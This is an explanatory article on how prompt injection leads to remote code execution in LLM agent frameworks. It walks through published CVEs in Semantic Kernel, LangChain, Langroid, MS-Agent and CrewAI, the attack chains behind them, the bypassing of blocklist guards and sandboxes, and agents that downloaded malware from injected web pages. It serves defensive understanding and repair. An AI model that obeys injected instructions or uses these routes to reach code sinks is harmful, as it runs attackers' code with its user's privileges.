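# Remote code execution through prompt injection in LLM agent frameworks

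## What are prompt injection, remote code execution and agent frameworks?

Prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow instructions its operator or user did not give. Remote code execution (RCE) is when an attacker runs code of their choice on a machine they have no right to control. An agent framework is software that builds prompts for a language model, parses its output and carries out the actions specified in that output. If one of those actions can start a program, someone who uses prompt injection to steer the model's output may be able to start programs too.

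Microsoft (2026) demonstrated this in May 2026 on Semantic Kernel, its own agent framework. A single prompt started the Windows calculator on the machine where the agent was running. Starting the calculator is the customary harmless proof, because an attacker who can do that can usually start something worse. The attack worked through the agent's normal job of interpreting language, choosing a tool and passing parameters into code, so it needed no browser exploit or memory-corruption bug.

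### One turn of an agent

An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses tool calls and reads their results. The model takes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs more tokens, so it cannot open a file or start a process by itself. The framework does everything else, including opening files and starting processes. It is ordinary software that runs on a developer's laptop or a company's server with whatever permissions that machine gives it.

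Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a newly reported bug. The framework begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever built the application. It adds a description of each available tool, with the tool's name, purpose and arguments, and then the developer's request. Markers between these parts indicate where each one came from, but the model still receives a single run of tokens. It responds with either text for the user or a tool call: structured output that names a function and its arguments. Here that might be a function for fetching bug reports, with the number of the report as its argument. The framework parses this output, finds the function, runs it and appends the result to the sequence. Then it calls the model again on the longer sequence. In outline:

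```
context = system_prompt + tool_descriptions + user_request
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    if output is a tool call:
        result = run(output.function, output.arguments)
        context = context + output + result
    else:
        return output to the user
```

The call to `run` carries out the action the model has requested. The line below it adds the text of the bug report to the same context as the system prompt, and on a public project anyone with an account may have written that report. If the model produces another tool call on the next pass, `run` receives a function name and arguments, but no record of whose text led the model to choose them.

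Real frameworks add memory, error handling and sometimes several cooperating models, but the loop stays recognisable. Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to separate programs, called servers, that offer tools. With MCP, the tool descriptions may also come from a third party.

### Prompt injection

The software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, gave the attack the name that stuck. He was writing on 12 September 2022 about examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside's prompt asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, to translate a piece of text into French. The text was a sentence telling the model to drop the translation and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did so even when the prompt warned in advance that the text might contain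 such a trick. (Willison was not quite the first to notice. The phrase had appeared on Twitter that May, and in the same month Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI as "command injection".)

Willison argued that this mattered because developers were building products on GPT-3 by adding the user's text to the end of an instruction and sending the model the combined string. He named prompt injection after SQL injection, a flaw in web applications that paste a visitor's entry straight into a command written in SQL, the database language. An entry containing SQL syntax can then change what the command does. Programmers fix this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but in April 2023 he added a note to the post calling that extremely difficult, if not impossible,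 on current architectures.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that comparing the two falsely reassures web developers, because a database treats commands and data differently while a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

Joining strings into a prompt can cause trouble even without an attacker. Willison once saw a chatbot answer a question about the meaning of life in the character of a gerbil. The chatbot used retrieval, searching the documentation of one of his programs for related passages and putting them into a prompt with the question. The closest match was a set of release notes that contained a sample prompt asking a model to play a gerbil.

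Goodside's examples are direct prompt injection, because the attacker typed the prompt. An indirect prompt injection is placed in content the model reads while working, such as a web page, file, issue or tool result. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. The applicant never uses the software, and the recruiter, its legitimate user, sees nothing unusual. Apostol Vassilev listed prompt injection and indirect prompt injection among the main classes of attack on generative AI when he presented the 2025 edition of the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

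Willison (2025), in his running series of posts *Prompt injection*, distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, which is getting a model to break its own rules, for example to explain how to make a weapon. Jailbreaking attacks a model's safety training, whereas prompt injection attacks an application built on a model and requires the application to have joined trusted text with untrusted text. People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, and the two do overlap. Some chat products keep part of their safety rules in the system prompt, so an injection that overrides the system prompt also jailbreaks the product. Jailbreaking techniques can also help an injection get past a defence.

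The difference between prompt injection and jailbreaking matters to anyone buying a filter. Willison's example of an injection is an email that asks a personal assistant program to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a stranger. The request is not offensive or illegal on its face, so a detector trained on jailbreaks would probably let it through. The problem is, if anything, worse with agents that run code. "Install this package and run the setup script" is an ordinary request from a developer, so whether it is an attack depends on who wrote it.

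### Sinks, untrusted text and the confused deputy

Security analysts call an operation a sink if it is dangerous when an attacker controls its input. Examples include evaluating a string as a Python expression, starting a process and, less obviously, writing to a configuration file from which another program later takes commands. The defect is an open path from untrusted text to a sink, not the sink itself, since a coding agent that could not run tests would be of little use. Untrusted text is any text in the model's context that someone other than the operator or user could have written.

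Under that definition, whether text is trusted depends on who could have written it, which is a fact about the system around the agent. A bug report in a company's own tracker, on the company's own server, is still untrusted if the public can file reports there, even if the text looks harmless.

When an injection reaches a sink, the attacker's code runs with the permissions of the agent's process, unless a sandbox (an environment that limits which files, networks and processes the running code can reach) confines it. On a developer's machine, the agent may already have access to source code, saved passwords and other servers, so the attacker does not have to steal that access.

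Computer security calls this pattern a confused deputy, after Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translated users' source code, had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept statistics on its own use there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it replace the billing records with debugging output.

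Hardy could not find a faulty component. The code that wrote debugging output to a file of the user's choice was correct until somebody gave the compiler its extra permission. He concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the operators, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given write. Following Hardy, the field uses "confused deputy" to mean a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

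An agent fits the description well. It holds the user's permissions and acts on text from strangers, and a tool call doesn't show whether it serves the user or a stranger. Hardy's fix for the compiler was to replace bare file names with "capabilities", references that identify a file and carry the permission to write to it. The compiler would then have used the user's own permission for the user's file. David C accepts that designers can mitigate classical confused deputies, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone can remove the confusion from the model itself. He advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

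### From mock tools to real ones

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection and explored what an attacker might do with the technique. They also argued that when a model retrieves outside text, processing that text is analogous to executing arbitrary code.

In 2023, the comparison between prompt injection and code execution was still an analogy. The main test bed was a purpose-built chat application that used OpenAI models and had tools for searching, reading the current web page, fetching an address, handling email and storing notes. Every tool returned prepared content, and the agent could not reach any real system. In these tests, one injection made the model fetch new instructions from a mock attacker's server before answering each request. Another made the model save the injected text in its notes, so it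 took effect again when the model read them in a later session. A third spread by making the model email it to contacts in the user's address book.

Greshake and colleagues also tested two real products. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, could read the page open in the browser, so they hid instructions in web pages stored on their own computer and opened those. They kept the pages off the public web to avoid affecting other people. The hidden text steered the assistant, usually for the rest of the conversation. The attack worked less well on GitHub Copilot, which at that time suggested lines of code as a programmer typed. A comment in an imported package could influence the suggestions, but it had much less effect inside a larger program.

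The study gives no success rates, but the injections often worked as first written, even with spelling mistakes. None of the tools ran code, so the study did not demonstrate RCE. The attacker's text only changed what a model wrote and which mock functions it called.

Around the same time, a prompt did lead to code execution by a different route. In March 2023, AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, published a record of an earlier attack on MathGPT, a website that answered mathematics questions. Such an application has a model write Python to solve the problem, then runs the code. According to Learn Prompting's *Code injection*, the attacker reportedly obtained the site's OpenAI key, and the site has since fixed the vulnerability. The attack reached a sink on a real server, but the attacker was the user, typing directly into the site.

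In early 2023, third-party text could steer a model and an application could run code that a model wrote, but these happened in separate programs. General-purpose agents combined them. In October 2024 Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had demonstrated an attack on Claude Computer Use, a demo in which Anthropic's model operated a desktop computer. Rehberger put up a web page with a one-line request to download and launch a file. The agent did so, and the file was malware that gave him remote control of the machine. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison recorded the same trick working in August 2025 on OpenHands, a coding agent, along with an RCE flaw in GitHub Copilot, which by then was an agent that could edit files. The main change since 2023 was in the tools that models could use, since Rehberger's page was no more sophisticated than the injections Greshake and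 colleagues had tried.

### The threat model

A threat model sets out what an attacker can and cannot do. In the case that matters most here, the attacker can do little more than write some content that the agent will read. They have no login on the victim's machine or service, and they cannot alter the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the system prompt or the framework's code. The user is honest and has asked for something reasonable.

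Attackers can usually get their text in front of an agent easily. Greshake and colleagues distinguish passive delivery, where the attacker leaves text on a page or in a code repository and waits for a model to retrieve it, from active delivery, such as emailing someone whose assistant program reads the inbox. An attacker can also trick a user into pasting the text in. Many agent frameworks are open source, so an attacker can install the same one and practice the attack. Text on a public page is also tried on every agent that reads it, so even an injection that usually fails may be worth leaving there.

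Direct injection counts as RCE only when the machine belongs to somebody else. For example, a user who tells a hosted service like MathGPT to delete files is attacking the operator, because the code runs on the operator's server. It isn't an attack if the user tells an agent on their own laptop to delete their own files.

In June 2026, Microsoft described an attack it named AutoJack on AutoGen Studio, a tool for building agents (Microsoft, 2026). If a browsing agent opened a single malicious web page, the page could lead to code execution on the machine running the agent. The attacker would have needed no account on the machine and no direct connection to it. Many developer tools accept connections from their own machine on the assumption that only its owner can make them. A browsing agent on that machine breaks this assumption because a stranger's page can reach those local services through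 the agent. The maintainers fixed the flaw during development, and the vulnerable component never went into a packaged release.

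## How does injected text end up running as code?

An injection leads to remote code execution only when four conditions hold together:

1. Untrusted text reaches the model's context.
2. The model's output comes to depend on that text.
3. The framework passes the output, or something built from it, to a sink.
4. The sink runs with privileges worth having.

In symbols:

```
y = M(p, u)   model M turns trusted prompt p and untrusted text u into output y
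c = g(y)      the framework extracts or builds something executable, c, from y
E(c)          the sink E executes c with the privileges of its process
```

The attacker chooses only `u`. The attack succeeds if any `u` the attacker can supply leads to a `c` that does harm when `E` runs it.

### Breaking the chain

A program that runs code carelessly is still safe from outsiders if they can't write `u`, as with a calculator that reads only its owner's questions. Few agents can work this way, because people often want them to read web pages and bug reports.

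If `y` is instead the same whatever `u` contains, the attacker's wording makes no difference. Only the part of the output that `g` uses has to stay fixed, so the model can still read a page and summarise it. To keep that part fixed, an application could, for instance, choose which tools to call before it fetches the page.

Training a model to disregard instructions in documents only makes it follow them less often. If an injection works once in a hundred tries and a hundred agents read it, the chance that at least one follows it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, assuming the tries are independent. Screening the incoming text is also hard. Liu, Deng and colleagues point out in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* that many different prompts can lead a model to write the same code, so a filter on prompts has to recognise all of them.

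The guarantee is much stronger if `g(y)` is harmless for every possible model output `y`. The defender then doesn't need to predict the model's behavior, because the protection would hold even if the attacker wrote `y` directly.

Taking away the sink's privileges prevents the harm, although the attacker's code still runs. In a sandbox with no passwords, useful files or network access, there is nothing worth stealing and no way to send data out.

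The AutoJack attack on AutoGen Studio shows that a defender can prevent this kind of attack without restricting what the agent reads. In AutoJack, `u` came from a hostile web page, and a privileged service on the developer's own machine provided the access. Microsoft concluded that the interfaces through which such services take commands need authentication, authorisation and isolation. With those protections, a browsing agent could read the hostile page and still be unable to command the service.

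Security staff at NVIDIA start from much the same worst case as David C. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* takes "Assume prompt injection" as its guiding principle and divides an attack into stages to find places to interrupt it. At the Black Hat security conference, Lynch and Harang (2025), in *From Prompts to Pwns*, advised developers to be very careful about which tools an agent can reach. In the notation above, assuming the worst means assuming the attacker can choose any `y` and putting the defence in `g` and `E`.

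Liu and colleagues also wrote down a formal definition, for the functions that a framework offers to application developers. Such a function is vulnerable if it takes user input, involves a model, and eventually executes code that comes from either the model's response or the input itself. The definition covers the middle of the chain and says nothing about privileges or about who wrote the input. (In their threat model, the attacker is simply a user of somebody else's hosted application.)

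The sink, where the model's output runs as code, can be several calls below the function a developer uses. One example comes from LangChain, a popular open-source framework for building applications on language models. A developer who only wants to let users ask questions about a table of data calls `create_csv_agent`. That function calls another one for a more general kind of table, which sets up an agent with a Python tool. The tool passes the model's code to `exec`, Python's built-in function for running a string as a program.

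### Three routes from output to execution

A model's output can reach a sink in several ways, which *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) sorts by what the model contributes. The paper counts a flaw as "LLM-in-the-loop" only if exploiting it requires the model to do something, which excludes many bugs in AI software. For example, a crafted model file could run code on a machine that loaded it with Transformers, a widely used library for language models. That code runs during loading, before the model produces any output, so prompt injection plays no part.

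**The model writes code or an expression, and the application executes it.** This is the most common route in Ma and colleagues' collection. Testers at NVIDIA say that one of the most serious and recurring problems is running `exec` or `eval` on model output with too little isolation. (`eval` evaluates a string as a single Python expression.) Developers may add these functions to draw plots, and sometimes go on to use them for calculations, database queries and data analysis.

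Executable code can be hard to spot in an agent's output. In Langroid, another agent framework, one agent fills in a structured query plan, and one field of the plan holds a calculation to perform on a table. Langroid passed the contents of that field to an evaluator, which ran them as code. Ma and colleagues describe how an attacker could induce the agent to put a malicious expression there.

**The model chooses a tool or fills in its arguments.** Here `y` doesn't need to contain code. A function name and a file path are enough if the function can do damage. In a second Semantic Kernel flaw, for example, the framework accidentally gave the model access to a function that wrote files to the host machine. Ma and colleagues' example is a flaw in mcp-markdownify-server, an MCP server.

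**Downstream software parses or renders the output unsafely.** If the program that parses a tool call evaluates an argument as Python to find out whether it is a number or a list, the parser can run injected code even if the tool itself is harmless. Ma and colleagues classify a flaw in the tool-call parser of vLLM, a program for serving models, as an example of this. Similarly, a chat window that renders an answer as a web page without sanitizing it may run a script contained in the answer in the reader's browser.

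These routes can overlap, and the two examples below differ mainly in whether anybody asked the model for code.

### LLMMathChain: a model asked to write code

LangChain packages common sequences of steps as "chains". LLMMathChain, from early 2023, was a chain for arithmetic, which language models did badly at the time. It put the question into a prompt, had the model write something Python could compute, ran it and returned the answer. The website MathGPT, attacked in the same period, worked on the same principle.

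If the question got the model to write some other program, LLMMathChain ran that program instead. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry dated 5 April 2023 in the public catalogue of software flaws, lists LangChain versions up to 0.0.131 as open to prompt injection attacks that execute arbitrary code through `exec`. In terms of the chain, `u` was the question, or any outside text that an application had put into it, `y` was a program, and `g` passed the program along nearly unchanged.

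NVIDIA's red team identified and verified the flaw, and LangChain contributors found it independently. It scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. According to NVIDIA, version 0.0.141 fixed the exploit its team had found.

A calculator needs only numbers, operators and a few functions such as square roots, so it can use a smaller language than Python. LLMMathChain later used numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions. However, Miggo's *CVE-2023-39631* explains that numexpr's `evaluate` function called Python's `eval` on unsanitised text, so a crafted "maths expression" could still execute code. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-162*, published in September 2023, records the resulting flaw in LangChain 0.0.245 and its fix in 0.0.308. Numexpr's repair, in version 2.8.5, was a pattern check that rejects text containing certain characters.

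So the code that executed the injected text had moved from LangChain into a dependency, and someone reading LangChain's code would have seen only a call to a maths library. If the evaluator had parsed the arithmetic itself and never passed text to Python, an attacker could have caused little more than wrong answers and very slow calculations.

### The hotel finder: a city name that became code

The Semantic Kernel attack that started the Windows calculator used a hotel search. Microsoft's researchers had built a small demonstration agent with a collection of hotel records and a tool called `search_hotels`, which took a city as its argument. The agent's records were in the framework's In-Memory Vector Store, which keeps data in the program's memory instead of a database. A vector store finds records similar in meaning to a query by comparing lists of numbers that represent the records and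 the query.

When a user types "Find hotels in Paris", the model responds with a call to `search_hotels` with the city set to Paris. The search plugin then narrows the collection to hotels in that city before it ranks what is left by similarity. Microsoft traced the flaw to the narrowing step. The plugin pasted the city into a line of Python source code:

```
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

A lambda is a small function without a name. This one takes a record and returns true if the record's city is Paris. The plugin built it as a string and passed it to `eval`.

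Only the quotation marks make "Paris" data here. If the city name contains a quotation mark, the string can end early, and Python parses whatever follows as part of the expression. This is the same mistake as SQL injection, except that the injected code is Python instead of SQL and the input comes from a model instead of a web form. No one had asked the model for code; the developer of a hotel agent would have declared a tool with an ordinary text argument, and the framework then turned that argument into code.

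In Semantic Kernel's older interface, a developer built a filter as an object, for example by stating that the field "category" should equal "AI". The filter was data, made up of a field, a comparison and a value. In June 2025 Microsoft (2025) presented lambda expressions as the replacement, arguing that they were readable and type-safe and that a programmer's editor could catch mistakes in them during development. This is a reasonable argument for lambdas that a developer writes by hand. But the source code that Microsoft (2025) added that month also accepted filters as strings, and the default function for turning a tool's arguments into a filter produced strings. An editor can't check the code in those strings during development, because it is generated only after the model has chosen a value, such as a city.

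According to Microsoft, the attack requires that the attacker can influence the agent's inputs through prompt injection and that the agent uses the search plugin with the In-Memory Vector Store in its default configuration. The injection provides the first two links of the chain, and the default configuration provides the path to the sink. Microsoft assumes the necessary privileges, which is reasonable because the expression ran inside the agent's own process on the host.

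The default configuration considerably narrows the exposure. Microsoft's documentation recommends the in-memory store for prototypes and high-speed in-memory operations, and the official workaround for anyone who could not upgrade was to avoid it in production. Even so, Microsoft (2026) gave the flaw a base score of 9.9 out of 10 in a March advisory, though it knew of no exploitation. A prototype on a developer's laptop can be a worthwhile target because the laptop holds real passwords, even if the prototype's hotel data is made up.

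Someone reading only the public record might not have connected this flaw with prompts. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), from February, describes remote code execution in the store's filter functionality and does not mention a language model. Microsoft's researchers published how a prompt could reach the filter in May. Ma and colleagues had the same problem when they assembled their collection. Existing records don't reliably show whether an exploit involves a model, so five researchers had to reconstruct the attack paths by hand.

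### Why the blocklist failed

Semantic Kernel's developers knew that `eval` was dangerous, so they added a validator to check each filter first. The validator parsed the filter into an abstract syntax tree, in which each part of an expression (a name, a comparison, a function call) is a node. It rejected anything that was not a lambda and searched the tree for dangerous names, such as those of functions that execute code or open files. If the filter passed, Python evaluated it in an environment without the usual built-in functions.

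Each of these measures left a gap. A lambda can contain almost any expression, so requiring one did very little to restrict the code inside it. The list of names was incomplete, and the search covered only some of the ways Python code can refer to something. Attackers can often do without the built-in functions that were removed. Even a trivial Python value has a reference to its type, which leads to other types. An expression that starts from a harmless value can therefore reach much of what the process has loaded, including the code for running programs.

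This is a general weakness of blocklists in dynamic languages, which let a program look up and assemble its own parts while it runs. A blocklist is safe only if it rejects every dangerous expression, so whoever writes it has to know them all. Python has an enormous number of them, and each library the application imports can add more. An allowlist is safe if it accepts no dangerous expressions. To check that, a reviewer only has to understand the expressions it accepts, and a hotel filter needs very few.

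Omissions are also easier to notice in an allowlist than in a blocklist. If an allowlist is missing an entry, a legitimate filter stops working and a user complains, whereas a missing blocklist entry causes no visible problem until an attacker finds it.

### The four-part repair

Microsoft describes the repaired validator as four layers:

| Layer | What it does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Node types | Accepts only safe constructs such as comparisons, boolean logic, arithmetic and literal values | Allowlist |
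| Function calls | Accepts calls only to functions known to be safe | Allowlist |
| Attributes | Rejects attributes that lead from a value into Python's class hierarchy | Blocklist |
| Bare names | Accepts only the lambda's own parameter, such as `x` | Allowlist |

Together, these restrictions limit the filter to a much smaller language than Python. The only permitted name is the one for the record itself, so a bare name can't refer to a module or a built-in function.

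The attribute layer is still a blocklist because filters have to read attributes such as `x.city`, and different developers give their records different fields. A stricter design might accept only the fields declared for each collection. This blocklist is less worrying than the old one because the other layers limit what an attacker could do with an attribute it missed, but it is the part of the repair that most depends on someone anticipating every dangerous attribute.

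Blocking dangerous attribute names also closed the official vulnerability. Miggo's *CVE-2026-26030* finds that the patch adds a set of forbidden attribute names and raises an error when a filter uses one. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) likewise links the fixed version, 1.39.4, to a change that blocks such names. The wider repair seems to have taken several releases. NewReleases lists a note for version 1.39.2 that the developers "inversed the filter logic" for in-memory stores, which may refer to the switch from a blocklist to an allowlist. It also lists a further "refinement" of the filter in version 1.41.0.

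All four layers inspect code after the framework has built it. A more direct fix is to keep the city from becoming code, which Microsoft's source code now also does. It converts the value into a quoted Python literal before inserting it, so a quotation mark inside a city name remains a character in a string. The framework could go further and replace the generated code with an ordinary function that compares the record's city with a variable, which would be the equivalent of a parameterised query in SQL.

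Restrictions like these break searches that people rely on when the validator is too strict. Ma and colleagues saw this difficulty when they asked AI repair agents, running on models such as GPT-5.2-Codex, to fix LLM-in-the-loop flaws. On average, 72.3% of the generated patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests but not both.

Upgrading also does nothing about past attacks. Microsoft advises operators to work out how long each agent ran a vulnerable version, then check the host machine for signs of an attack during that period, such as an agent process that started a command line or made unexpected outgoing connections. Operators can find these signs without having to recognise the malicious prompt.

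### Was the model at fault?

Microsoft's researchers concluded that the vulnerability was in their own company's framework and its tools, which trusted the tool calls that the model produced. They said the model "isn't the issue", because it was "behaving exactly as designed" when it turned language into those calls.

One way to test this is to change one component at a time. Replacing the model leaves the flaw in place, and an attacker only has to find a prompt that gets the new model to pass the right string. Repairing the framework stops the attack whatever the model outputs. Miggo's analysis describes the flaw entirely in terms of a crafted filter string, and a web form that fed a visitor's entry into the same filter would have been just as exposed, with no model involved. For the hotel finder, Microsoft is right that the repair belonged in the framework.

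The claim that the model behaved "exactly as designed" is harder to defend. Liu and colleagues say this kind of attack exploits defects in both the model and the application: developers can't reliably constrain the model's output, and the application executes that output without adequate checks. A model that never passed on a malformed city name would also have stopped the attack. Microsoft partly concedes this in its public exercise based on the hotel agent, where players have to get past the agent's natural-language defences as well as the Python filter.

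Whether the model behaved as designed also depends on who gave the instructions. In Microsoft's demonstration, the prompt itself demanded a search with the malicious argument, so the model did what its user asked. If the same demand had been hidden in a hotel review that the agent read while working for someone else, the model would have followed a stranger's instructions at its user's expense, and it is hard to see how anyone designed it to do that. Microsoft seems to use "designed" to mean only that the tool call was well formed, which would have been true in both cases.

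Since all four conditions are necessary, it is more useful to ask who could have reliably prevented the attack with reasonable effort than which condition caused it. The framework's developers could have done so with a modest change to a filter, while better training would have left some chance of failure in every model. Microsoft's practical rule is to treat any tool parameter the model can influence as attacker-controlled input. This rule is sound even if the model was also defective.

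Not all framework vendors readily accept this responsibility. Callahan's *Agent Frameworks Fail Security Boundary Test* reports that the security company Check Point disclosed flaws in several agent frameworks in August 2026, and that Google at first refused to call the one in its framework a bug.

The rule helps less when the tool needs to execute code. A hotel search doesn't need general Python and a calculator needs only arithmetic, so a developer can remove the dangerous expressions and lose almost nothing. But a coding agent has to install packages and run tests, and a command prompted by a stranger's bug report may be identical to one the user wanted. Inspecting the command can't distinguish the two, so the defender has to know whose text led to it or limit what it can access.

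## Where do agent-building libraries and tool servers go wrong?

Microsoft could fix the filter behind the hotel search without removing anything useful to developers. Similar defects have appeared in other agent-building libraries, in MCP servers and in the programs that run models. In each case the developers trusted something an attacker could influence, such as an expression the model wrote, the list of functions the model could call, a filter in front of a shell, the arguments of a tool call, or a network connection from the same machine.

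### Expressions written by the model

A data-analysis agent answers questions about tables or collections of documents. If a user asks for the average rent of a two-bedroom flat, the model writes a short expression for pandas, Python's usual library for tables, and the framework evaluates it. This saves the developer from having to foresee every calculation a user might want. But the evaluator may also accept code that does much more than query data.

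GitLab's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025) traces how Langroid's LanceDocChatAgent passed the calculation field of a query plan to pandas' `eval()`. The call was in `compute_from_docs()`, a function in Langroid's vector store code. An attacker could use it to run commands on the host.

The attacker may be a user of the application. OSV's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025), which covers a related flaw in Langroid's TableChatAgent, gives a public-facing application as its example of risky use. Text in a table or document could have the same effect as a malicious question if the model reads it before writing the expression.

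Langroid's maintainers responded by sanitising input by default and adding warnings to the documentation. *CVE-2025-46725 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists 0.53.15 as the first repaired version, and the same release covered TableChatAgent. According to OSV, the filter in TableChatAgent was meant only to tackle "the most common attack vectors".

In February 2026, less than a year after the filter was added, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25481* (2026) reported a way to bypass it in versions up to 0.59.31. The filter had an allowlist of table operations, but one of its checks detected invalid input without stopping the evaluation. The filter also allowed access to attributes that lead from a harmless value to Python's internals, the same weakness that Microsoft had to fix in the hotel finder. Averlon's *CVE-2026-25481* scores the bypass at 9.6 out of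 10 and lists 0.59.32 as the fixed version.

An allowlist protects only the parts of an expression it covers. Langroid could avoid the problem by having the model fill in a form with a column, an operation and perhaps a grouping, and doing the calculation itself in ordinary code. Users would lose any calculation that didn't fit the form, which may be why the maintainers chose to repair the evaluator.

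### A file helper in the model's tool list

Semantic Kernel's second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, involves SessionsPythonPlugin, which runs an agent's Python code in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud. The sandbox has its own file system, and code inside it can't access the host, the machine where the agent runs. To move files in and out of the sandbox, the plugin has upload and download helper functions that run on the host.

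In the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, the download helper had a `[KernelFunction]` label, which Microsoft says was an accident. The framework describes every function with that label to the model as a tool it can call. The model could therefore call the helper and choose where on the host to save the file, and the helper didn't check the path.

Microsoft describes an attack in three steps:

1. Injected text gets the agent to create a malicious script inside the sandbox, where it can do no harm to the host.
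2. The text then gets the agent to download the script into the host's Windows Startup folder.
3. Windows runs the script the next time the user signs in.

The sandbox's isolation was sound, but the attacker's file left through a feature that the developers had built to move legitimate files out. The harmful tool call contained only a file name and a destination, so checking its arguments for code would have found nothing. The sink was a file write, and Windows executed the file later, possibly long after the conversation ended. On a server where nobody signs in, the attacker would need to find some other file that a program reads and acts on.

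The upload helper had a similar flaw in both the Python and .NET versions. It accepted any path on the host, so an attacker could use prompt injection to copy private keys or passwords into the sandbox, where the attacker's code could read them.

Microsoft's main fix was to delete the label. The model can no longer see or call the download helper, which Microsoft says is enough to break the whole chain. Developers can still call the helper from their own code, so Microsoft also added a path check. The check works out the full destination path before comparing it with a list of permitted directories, because a path can start in a permitted directory and then step back out of it. The equivalent checks for uploads are off until a developer turns them on.

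NVD's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* lists 1.71.0 as the fixed version. For developers who can't upgrade, it suggests a filter that checks each call to the two helpers and accepts only allowlisted paths. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026) rates the flaw 9.9.

Developers could catch this kind of mistake with a simple test that lists every function the model can call and fails when a new one appears, so that someone has to decide whether the model should have it. Without that list, a reviewer reading the source code has to notice one misplaced label above a function that otherwise looks fine.

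### Shell and code tools with a weak guard

Developers who give an agent a shell or a Python interpreter know it is dangerous and usually put some guard around it, in which case the defect that can be patched is in the guard.

MS-Agent, a lightweight agent framework from the Chinese model-sharing platform ModelScope, includes a tool that runs operating-system commands. Before running a command, it calls `check_safe()`, which compares the command with a list of forbidden patterns. An agent might pick up an attacker's text while summarising a document or analysing code. In *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026), the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for software vulnerabilities at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that an attacker could get past this check and run arbitrary commands with the agent's privileges. The flaw is tracked as CVE-2026-2256.

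Blocklists are even weaker for a shell than for Python expressions. A shell rewrites a command before running it, for example by filling in variables and removing quotation marks. A pattern check examines the text before these changes, so the command it approves may differ from the one the shell runs. The CERT Coordination Center advised replacing the blocklist with a strict allowlist and running the agent in a sandbox or with minimal privileges. Ken Johnson of DryRun Security goes further in *MS-Agent Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Agents* (Underhill, 2026). He says it is "backwards" to let agents generate arbitrary commands and then add pattern checks.

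The CERT Coordination Center notified ModelScope on 15 January 2026 but had received neither a statement nor a patch when it published on 2 March. OSV's *CVE-2026-2256* (2026) lists versions up to v1.6.0rc1 as affected and gives a severity of only 6.5, based on a low impact on confidentiality and integrity. That seems inconsistent with arbitrary command execution, which can let an attacker read or change anything the agent can. An operator who patches in order of severity score might have left this vulnerability until last.

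CrewAI, a framework for building teams of cooperating agents, had a more elaborate guard. Its Code Interpreter Tool normally ran Python inside a Docker container, which isolates software from the rest of the machine. If Docker was unavailable, the tool fell back to SandboxPython, a restricted version of Python that ran without a container. The CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) describes four flaws in the framework, two of them in this setup.

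The first, CVE-2026-2275, arose because SandboxPython's blocklist of modules omitted `ctypes`, a standard Python module for calling C functions. Restrictions on Python code don't apply to those functions, so a program that can call them can escape the sandbox. An agent was exposed only if its developer had added the Code Interpreter Tool or enabled code execution in the agent's settings.

The tool's other flaw, CVE-2026-2287, was that it fell back to running code with less isolation when Docker was unavailable. The CERT Coordination Center said that CrewAI didn't properly check whether Docker was still running. CrewAI replied that the tool checked at the start of every execution and that its documentation described the fallback. But it acknowledged that users may expect Docker isolation throughout, and that a "silent fallback" could leave code less isolated than they thought. CERT and CrewAI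 disagree about how good the check was, but agree that the tool still ran code without Docker. If it had returned an error instead, the attacker's code would not have run.

Even with Docker running, CrewAI's *CodeInterpreterTool* was only partly isolated. Its documentation page said the tool was safe regardless of what the code contained, but further down included a warning that the container could access the current working directory and any sensitive files there.

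The remaining two flaws didn't let attackers run code. CVE-2026-2285 let a tool for loading JSON files read any file on the server. CVE-2026-2286 was a server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker can't reach directly. CrewAI's search tools did not properly validate the addresses they received, so an injection could point them at internal services belonging to a company or its cloud provider. The CERT Coordination Center warned that attackers could use both flaws to steal credentials.

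CrewAI changed its mind about the repair. It first planned to add `ctypes` and related modules to the blocklist, and was considering an option to refuse to run without Docker. By 20 May 2026 it had removed the whole tool, Docker container included, and it now tells developers to use an external sandbox service. CrewAI lists the removal in the release notes for version 1.14.0, along with new checks on paths and web addresses. These checks cover more than 20 tools, though a setting can turn off the protection. CrewAI says that current releases fix all four flaws. (The main text of the CERT Coordination Center's note still says that no complete patch exists. CrewAI's later statement is further down.)

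Removing the tool eliminates its flaws, but developers who need code execution now have to isolate it themselves. Some will use a proper sandbox, but others may write a few lines around `exec`, which would be less secure than the tool CrewAI removed.

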